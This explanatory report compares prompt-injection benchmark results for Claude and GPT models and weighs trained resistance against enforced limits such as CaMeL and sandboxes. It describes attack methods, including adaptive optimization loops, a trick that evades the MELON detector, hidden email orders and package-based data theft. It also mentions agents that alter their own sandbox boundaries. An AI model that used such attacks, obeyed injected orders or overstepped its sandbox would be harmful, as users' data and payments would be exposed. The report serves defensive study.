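| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | 97.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |

Cross takes the figure for GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). These are no longer the two companies' newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 on November 17.

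#### Why Opus 5 has two scores

Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, partly because the benchmark changed. The model had not become easier to attack. Contest participants tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models tend to do worse on the contest's attacks. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. In September it stopped reporting scores for some older models that had been targets in recent contests, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

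The new attacks seem harder to resist. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on the larger version, with the attacker's success rate rising from 20.0% to 27.0%. The comparison is inexact because the 20.0% comes from Anthropic's card and the 27.0% from OpenAI's, which used 1,810 attacks instead of 1,804.

Anthropic's September tests of Opus 5 also included fallbacks for the first time. In a fallback, an older model answers a request that the classifiers in Anthropic's products have blocked as possible misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 may therefore have produced some of the responses that counted toward Opus 5's score. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for Opus 5, but it found that fallbacks did not make Fable 5.1 or Fable 5 less robust on this benchmark, so the harder attacks are probably the main reason for the higher score.

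#### Comparing Claude with OpenAI's models

On the larger version, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled but Claude without the protections that Anthropic designed specifically for prompt injection. This difference probably didn't favor Claude, so its advantage on these attacks seems real. In July, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%).

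The size of the gap is less certain. Fable 5.1's score reflects only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more would have changed it noticeably. Gray Swan also gives developers who take part in its contests the attacks that succeeded against their own models. A developer could train on these attacks, which would make similar ones in later benchmarks easier to resist.

An average over all scenarios can also hide a weakness in one kind of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. For someone who wants an agent to click through websites, the 4.1% is more relevant than the overall 1.0%.

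### How GPT-6 Astra can score both 99.79% and 8.5%

OpenAI's own test uses GPT-Red to write the attacks and averages the results over every query GPT-Red makes to the target model. By this measure, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. The share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% is nearly 14 times Astra's, which matters to developers who choose Sol because it is cheaper.

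An average over queries doesn't show how many scenarios the attacker eventually succeeded in. If GPT-Red queried a defender 100 times in each scenario, and succeeded once in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the defender would have resisted 99.5% of the queries but failed in 50% of the scenarios. The text of OpenAI's card for Astra doesn't give the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

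The counting method explains only part of the difference between Astra's two results. If 15 attempts each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time, still well below 8.5%. The rest probably comes from differences in the attacks. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attacks from GPT-Red, while the Gray Swan attacks came from people in contests and may exploit weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't find.

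Direct injections are measured separately. Astra resisted 99.99% of them, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the previous generation, with few failures on direct attacks and more when the attack arrived through tools or outside content. A single figure for "prompt injection" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the type of attack.

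### Claude's results by type of work

Anthropic publishes both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken, with and without safeguards. The table lists both for each test, success rate first. All results are for models that reason before acting. Shade had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario, and the browser tests allowed ten. The September results include fallbacks to older models.

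| Test | Opus 4.8, July | Opus 5, July | Opus 5, September | Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | – | – | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | – | – | 18.21%, 40 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
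| Computer use | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| The same, with probes | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 |
| The same, in auto mode | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

A model's results can vary widely between types of work, as VentureBeat pointed out about Opus 4.8. Attacks on that model succeeded more than four times as often in the browser as in coding, although the tests also used different attackers. Which type of work has the worse results can also change between tests. In July, Opus 5 did worse in the browser than in coding. In September, it did slightly worse in coding than in the browser against the original Shade, and far worse in coding against the stronger version.

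#### A stronger attacker

Gray Swan built the stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the original Shade to 90.93% with the stronger version. The low rate in the first test was therefore largely due to the original attacker's limits.

Anthropic calls the stronger test a "highly permissive threat model", because Shade trained on the same scenarios that it then attacked. A real attacker couldn't practice on an exact copy of a stranger's project. But the test shows that a good enough search can find a successful attack on Opus 5 in every one of these scenarios.

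The probes, which scan tool results for injections, stopped about 80% of the stronger Shade's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. In every scenario, at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded. The probes are therefore a serious obstacle to an attacker with only one attempt, but offer less protection against one who can try repeatedly.

#### When an older model answers

When Fable 5.1 was tested on coding tasks with the original Shade, many of the tasks triggered the classifier for cyberattacks, so Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Combining the two models' responses makes Fable 5.1 appear much easier to attack than Opus 5.

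The stronger Shade produced the same pattern. All of its successes in Fable 5.1's test came through Opus 4.8, and it failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A classifier meant to guard against a different danger had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. However, Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that didn't trigger the classifier. These may have been easier to handle safely, so the results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted attacks in the others.

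With the original Shade, Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Fallbacks probably also explain much of this rise, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in the September test.

#### A mistake in the settings

Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs it had labeled "without thinking", meaning that the model acted without reasoning first, had in fact used reasoning. A change in the default settings had turned it on. For Opus 5 operating a computer, the rate without thinking was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% after the correction, though fallbacks may account for some of the difference. A user who turns reasoning off may therefore get much less protection than the July figure suggested.

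### Tests in which no attack succeeded

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser, based on a perfect score in 129 scenarios. Anthropic got that score with auto mode on, so both the probes and the action classifier were running. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model reasoned first and 15 when it didn't.

The perfect score is mostly due to the safeguards. Opus 4.8 was far weaker on its own, with 31.5% of attacks succeeding, but in auto mode only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded. The test was demanding in one respect, because Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encountered the attack.

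A model with a perfect score on 129 scenarios could still fail on others, because the scenarios weren't a random sample of what attackers will try next. In the September test, for example, Anthropic generated the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models.

OpenAI also reported no successful attacks in its automated tests of dots, its always-on agents. In one test, each of 100 simulated dots received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. The attacks used realistic sender names and tried to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or redirect payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the records OpenAI inspected, the dots often flagged suspicious requests and asked the user about them.

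An inbox in which a third of the messages are attacks might make a model unusually suspicious. A second test avoids this problem. GPT-Red used the dot's responses to refine a single email over many attempts, and each version went to a dot that hadn't seen the earlier ones. None of the 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. But they came from only 100 chains of related emails, so they are weaker evidence than 2,638 unrelated attacks would be.

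Human testers found some attacks on dots that worked. OpenAI says these typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several applications. It judged the remaining risk acceptable for release. The contrast with the automated tests suggests that people still find approaches that GPT-Red doesn't.

### Why developers retire their tests

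OpenAI dropped two older tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", when it released GPT-6 Astra. Recent models had scored so close to perfect that the tests could no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for the same reason, after several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum. Its replacement is Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which has more realistic scenarios and includes computer use.

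OpenAI's older tests had become too easy, but attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a saturated test doesn't mean that the problem is solved. Replacing such tests is sensible, but it makes progress harder to follow because the figures before and after a change aren't comparable. Anthropic now plans to use the stronger Shade as its main coding test, and a reader who saw only the headline figures could conclude that Claude had suddenly become much worse.

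### What the figures leave out about real use

These figures don't show how often attacks succeed against users' agents in practice, because that also depends on how many injections the agents encounter, which nobody has measured well. Suppose agents read a billion pages, and 1% of the injections they read succeed. About ten attacks will succeed if one page in a million contains an injection, and about 1,000 if one page in 10,000 does.

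The tests probably exaggerate the danger from an ordinary attacker. Gray Swan selects attacks that have already worked, and Shade practices on the scenarios in advance. Anthropic notes that a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The tests could also make models look safer than they are because developers run them before release, while attackers can study a model for months afterward. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked its latest model directly. Such results would be useful evidence about new attacks, but in July 2026 the company was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5.

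An average also gives little information about how the harm would be distributed. Anthropic points out that an attacker can put one injection in a public webpage or shared document and reach every agent that processes it. A success rate of 1% could mean that each attack fools one agent in 100, or that 99 attacks out of 100 never work and the last one works on every agent. An attacker who found that last one could send it to thousands of people, who could not have known about this risk from the published rate.

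## Arguments over how far trained resistance can be trusted

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that training won't stop every injection, so they combine it with other protections. Their case for layers has three premises:

1. Each layer stops a substantial share of attacks.
2. The layers fail on different attacks, so a detector or a network limit will often stop an injection that fools the model.
3. Attackers can't cheaply find the few attacks that pass every layer.

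Security critics mostly accept the first premise but dispute the other two, at least for attackers willing to make some effort.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a model obeys 5% of the injections it reads, a detector misses 10% of them, and limits on outgoing data fail to stop 20% of attempted thefts. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001

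or one in 1,000. The best single layer would let through 50 times as many. Layers appeal to developers because a few mediocre protections can, on paper, do the work of one excellent protection.

The multiplication is valid only if an attack that passes one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Let M mean that the model obeys, D that the detector misses the injection, and L that the limits fail. Then the general formula is

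P(all three fail) = P(M) × P(D given M) × P(L given M and D)

The detector's overall miss rate therefore matters less than how often it misses the injections that fool the model. In the worst case, every injection that fools the model also gets past the detector and the limits, so the extra layers add nothing and the combined failure rate is 5%. Each layer has the same failure rate as before, so a developer who tests each one separately can't work out how well they protect users together.

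A trained model and a filter will probably miss some of the same attacks. The email about a "compliance validation system" looked like ordinary office mail, so it could fool ChatGPT and would also be hard for a filter to flag. Limits enforced in code tend to fail for other reasons, such as an attacker having an account on an approved site. A sandbox should therefore add more protection to a trained model than a classifier that has learned from similar attacks would.

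The browser tests that Anthropic published in November 2025 allow a rough check of whether safeguards fail independently of the model. If they did, they would stop about the same share of otherwise successful attacks on every model. The improved safeguards came close to doing so, but the original ones stopped a much smaller share for Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4. This difference may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the original safeguards mostly caught attacks that a better-trained model already resisted.

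However, even the improved safeguards stopped few of the professional red-teamers' attacks on Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's later test. A calculation based on the earlier test would have greatly overestimated their protection.

### When an attacker tunes one attack against every layer

The one-in-1,000 figure is an average over many attacks, but an attacker can look for one that works better than average. If a program writes 10,000 variations of an injection, about ten should pass all three layers, and the attacker needs to find only one of them.

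Feedback makes the search much faster. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked would need about 1,000 tries on average. One who can tell which layer stopped each try can deal with the layers one at a time and would need about 35, with 20 to fool the model, ten to get past the detector and five to get past the limits.

This calculation assumes that changing an attack to defeat one layer doesn't make it less effective against another, but sometimes it will. An order blunt enough to control the model may be easy to detect, and the model may ignore it if it is reworded to look harmless. Layers protect best when they force an attacker into this trade-off.

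### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defense. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, so this criticism comes partly from the developers' own staff.

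Each attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores it by trying it on the defended system, keeps the most promising versions and uses them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's parameters to calculate which changes in wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, with the score as its reward.
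- Search keeps a population of attacks, and a language model rewrites the best ones over many generations.
- Human red-teamers revise attacks by hand. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

The table shows results for some of the defenses against prompt injection.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
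| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

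On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, by contrast, the rate was as low as 1% for the two prompting defenses and 2% for Meta-SecAlign.

The MELON defense is easier to evade for an attacker who knows how it works. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, the call probably came from an injection. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent isn't summarizing, and the researchers' search soon found one.

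On a subset of scenarios and defenses, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every one. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because only one of hundreds of people had to succeed for a scenario to count as broken.

Nasr and colleagues also argue that adding more detectors would not solve the problem. Their attacks got past the model and every detector they tested, even when they combined several detectors. Many of the successful injections looked harmless, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging much more legitimate text. The researchers still recommend detectors as limited protection against unsophisticated attacks.

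Like Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, these results are a reason not to trust a low score on a fixed test, but they are weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude today. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search used each detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not what resources that would take. They mostly tested each defense on its own, and none of the 12 was the full set of protections around a commercial agent.

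They also accept that better training might help. In earlier research on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, but models became meaningfully more robust when researchers kept optimizing the attacks during training. OpenAI's self-play with GPT-Red is closer to the second approach than Meta-SecAlign's training was. But the image models became more robust only to the kinds of attack used in training.

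### The argument from retries

In Anthropic's browser figures of August 2025, 11.2% of attacks still worked. Willison called the company's approach the most "open-eyed" yet, but didn't think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to manage that risk through permission settings. This objection applies however the layers fail. An attacker who can cause a failure can keep trying, so a one-in-nine failure rate makes the product insecure and not merely unreliable.

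If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success is

k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69 / p

If each attempt has an independent 11.2% chance of success, an attacker needs about six attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1% the attacker needs 69 attempts, and at 0.1%, 693. Cutting the success rate tenfold therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is a small obstacle if a program sends the attack emails.

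The claim that any failure rate eventually leads to a breach is too strong if taken literally. Measured attack success rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts, and in some test scenarios every attempt failed. A particular trick might never work on a particular user's agent.

The argument is stronger when the attacker has many targets. An injection with a 0.1% success rate, sent once to each of 10,000 inboxes, would succeed about ten times if the results were independent. The developer couldn't detect this attack by looking for repeated attempts on one account. An attacker can also practice first on their own account with the same service, although the developer may notice.

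Critics conclude that agents need limits that work even when the model has obeyed the attacker. Meta presents its Agents Rule of Two as such a limit, saying that an agent that follows it has "deterministically reduced" the severity of its security risks. Willison also welcomed *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues. The paper proposes deliberately preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks, on the premise that an attacker could use an unrestricted agent to do anything its user could.

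### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) applies this idea to agents that use tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it looked like an important advance, and his *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) quotes a description of CaMeL's language models as "fundamentally untrusted components" within secure software.

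CaMeL sets the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes the original design's parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to send last month's sales figures to the address in Dana's latest email.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Dana's latest email, extracts the address, finds the sales file and sends it.
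2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model doesn't see the email.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second model that can't call tools. The interpreter stores the address this model returns.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
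5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies it.

Suppose Dana's email also contains an order in white text to forward all confidential mail. The planning model never reads the order, so the order can't add a step to the program. The second model reads it but can't carry it out. In the original email theft, the user asked only for a summary, so the program would have contained no step that sends mail.

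Separating the models doesn't stop every theft. The white text could get the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Dana's, and the program would then send the sales figures to the attacker. The labels are meant to prevent this. If the address doesn't belong to someone allowed to read the sales file, the policy denies the call. This is a form of information flow control, applied to each value instead of the whole context.

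CaMeL can therefore allow some messages and block others. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where an injection can still leak data in a plausible message. But CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing its policies correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticizes the use of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. An injection can still distort a summary, since a model has to read the text to summarize it.

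### What a fixed plan costs

An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding what to do with it. CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that handles the output in advance, so it needs to know the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo don't include this information. Like CaMeL's designers in their own tests, the researchers had to add it, which they consider a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

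Better descriptions don't help when the right step depends on what the agent finds. If a user asks an agent to get a project running, the planning model can't list the build commands before anyone has read the project's instructions. It also can't plan for an unexpected error message whose advice the agent would need to follow. A developer could let the agent revise its plan after reading such text, but an injection in the text could then influence the plan again.

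*SecureClaw* (2026) reports figures for this loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, the best result in the comparison. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a design that lets the agent choose each step as it goes. Under attack, CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks and SecureClaw 56.6%.

SecureClaw's designers ran these tests themselves, connecting CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo with their own adapter. CaMeL might do considerably better if someone else set it up, especially if this adapter described the tools poorly. The comparison supports the claim that fixed plans have a drawback, but 29 out of 97 is not a reliable measure of its size.

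Enforced limits don't always reduce an agent's usefulness this much. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that lets the agent plan freely but checks the effects of its actions at the boundary with outside systems. When Kairos refuses an action, it prompts the agent to continue with the rest of the user's request. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed without the defense.

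Kairos reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. Without attacks, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks with Kairos and 53.3% without it. Under attack, it completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Kairos also let some attacks through on both tests, so enforcing a rule outside the model doesn't by itself guarantee that attacks will fail.

Trained models have trouble with open-ended tasks too. *AgentDyn* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Meta-SecAlign completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn. The attack success rate rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on AgentDyn. Open-ended tasks are difficult because they often require an agent to act on what it reads, which is also what an attacker wants.

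### How the developers reply

Developers don't claim that training guarantees resistance. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. A month earlier, Anthropic called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent was immune.

Defenders of trained resistance first reply that failure rates keep falling, as they did on Gray Swan's benchmark between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Critics can accept this and still object that such tests don't include attacks that haven't been written yet.

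OpenAI also argues that its defenses make attacks more expensive. Suppose developing an injection costs an attacker D, and sending it to each of N people costs c. If it succeeds with probability p and each success is worth v, the attacker's expected profit is

N(pv − c) − D

Training lowers p, and layering defenses raises D. When the attacker has to tailor an attack to one company, N is small and these changes may well make the attack unprofitable. They are less effective against an injection that works on many people, because the attacker can spread D over all of them and c is close to zero for email. The developer's best response to such an injection may be to reduce N by detecting the attack early and blocking it for everyone else, which is why OpenAI's emphasis on finding and fixing attacks quickly makes sense.

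Developers can also argue that a somewhat less reliable defense that people leave on could prevent more harm than a strict one they disable. An agent held to a fixed plan can't do many of the open-ended jobs that make agents worth using, and strict limits need upkeep. Users may turn off limits they find too inconvenient. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that skips every permission request, though Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations.

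Both companies nevertheless use enforced limits, including cached browsing, link checks and sandboxes. They differ from the critics mainly over when those limits should apply. Codex starts without network access, as the critics would recommend, but Lockdown Mode and Claude Code's sandbox are optional.

#### Claims about Claude Code

Anthropic's staff have become more confident about resisting prompt injection in coding. Before auto mode became the default, Cat Wu of Anthropic said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". After Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts had succeeded in an outside test, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

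Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested an attack that auto mode might miss. A software package's instructions could tell an agent to download files before running the tests, using a second package that steals data. Because this looks like normal setup, Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent it. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

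Later that month The Register reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had successfully attacked Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026). Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, called it a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

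In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that people should run such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access. Willison later accepted a reader's point that the case was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions. The case doesn't show that Opus 5's training against injections failed, but it supports the critics' broader point that an attacker may find a route that neither training nor a classifier covers.

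### Enforced limits can fail too

The critics' alternative also assumes that code will enforce the right limits, which is open to question. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Fogel agrees that prompt injection is an unsolved problem in the architecture of language models, and wants companies to focus on limiting what a hijacked agent can do.

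But Fogel also described attacks in which lists of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run every command the attack needed. In other cases the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Fogel considers Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two useful for reducing harm but not complete defenses, since researchers have shown attacks that work when an agent meets only two of the three conditions.

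Developers can fix these failures more completely than they can fix a model's. Once a developer finds that an agent can rewrite its own sandbox settings, a code change can prevent this in every future attack, however the attack is worded. Retraining a model against a new injection makes similar ones less likely to succeed, but nobody can list which wordings still work. So although a guarantee from code is narrower than it may sound, people can check and repair it.

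### The standard of comparison

Part of the dispute is about what to compare an agent with. OpenAI says it wants people to trust its browser agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Even careful colleagues sometimes fall for scams, and companies still give employees access to email and bank accounts. By that standard, an agent is acceptable if it is deceived rarely enough, and the damage is limited enough, to make it worth using. In Anthropic's test, auto mode was far better than human reviewers at catching dangerous commands.

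Critics such as Willison compare agents with other software, where developers are expected to fix SQL injection flaws completely. A website that let one malicious input in 1,000 delete its database would be unacceptable, no matter how much it had improved since the previous year.

The comparison between an agent and a human colleague leaves out how alike the copies of a model are. A scam that fools one employee may not fool the next, who has different habits and knowledge. But millions of people may use agents that run on the same model, so an injection that works reliably on one agent has a good chance of working on many others.
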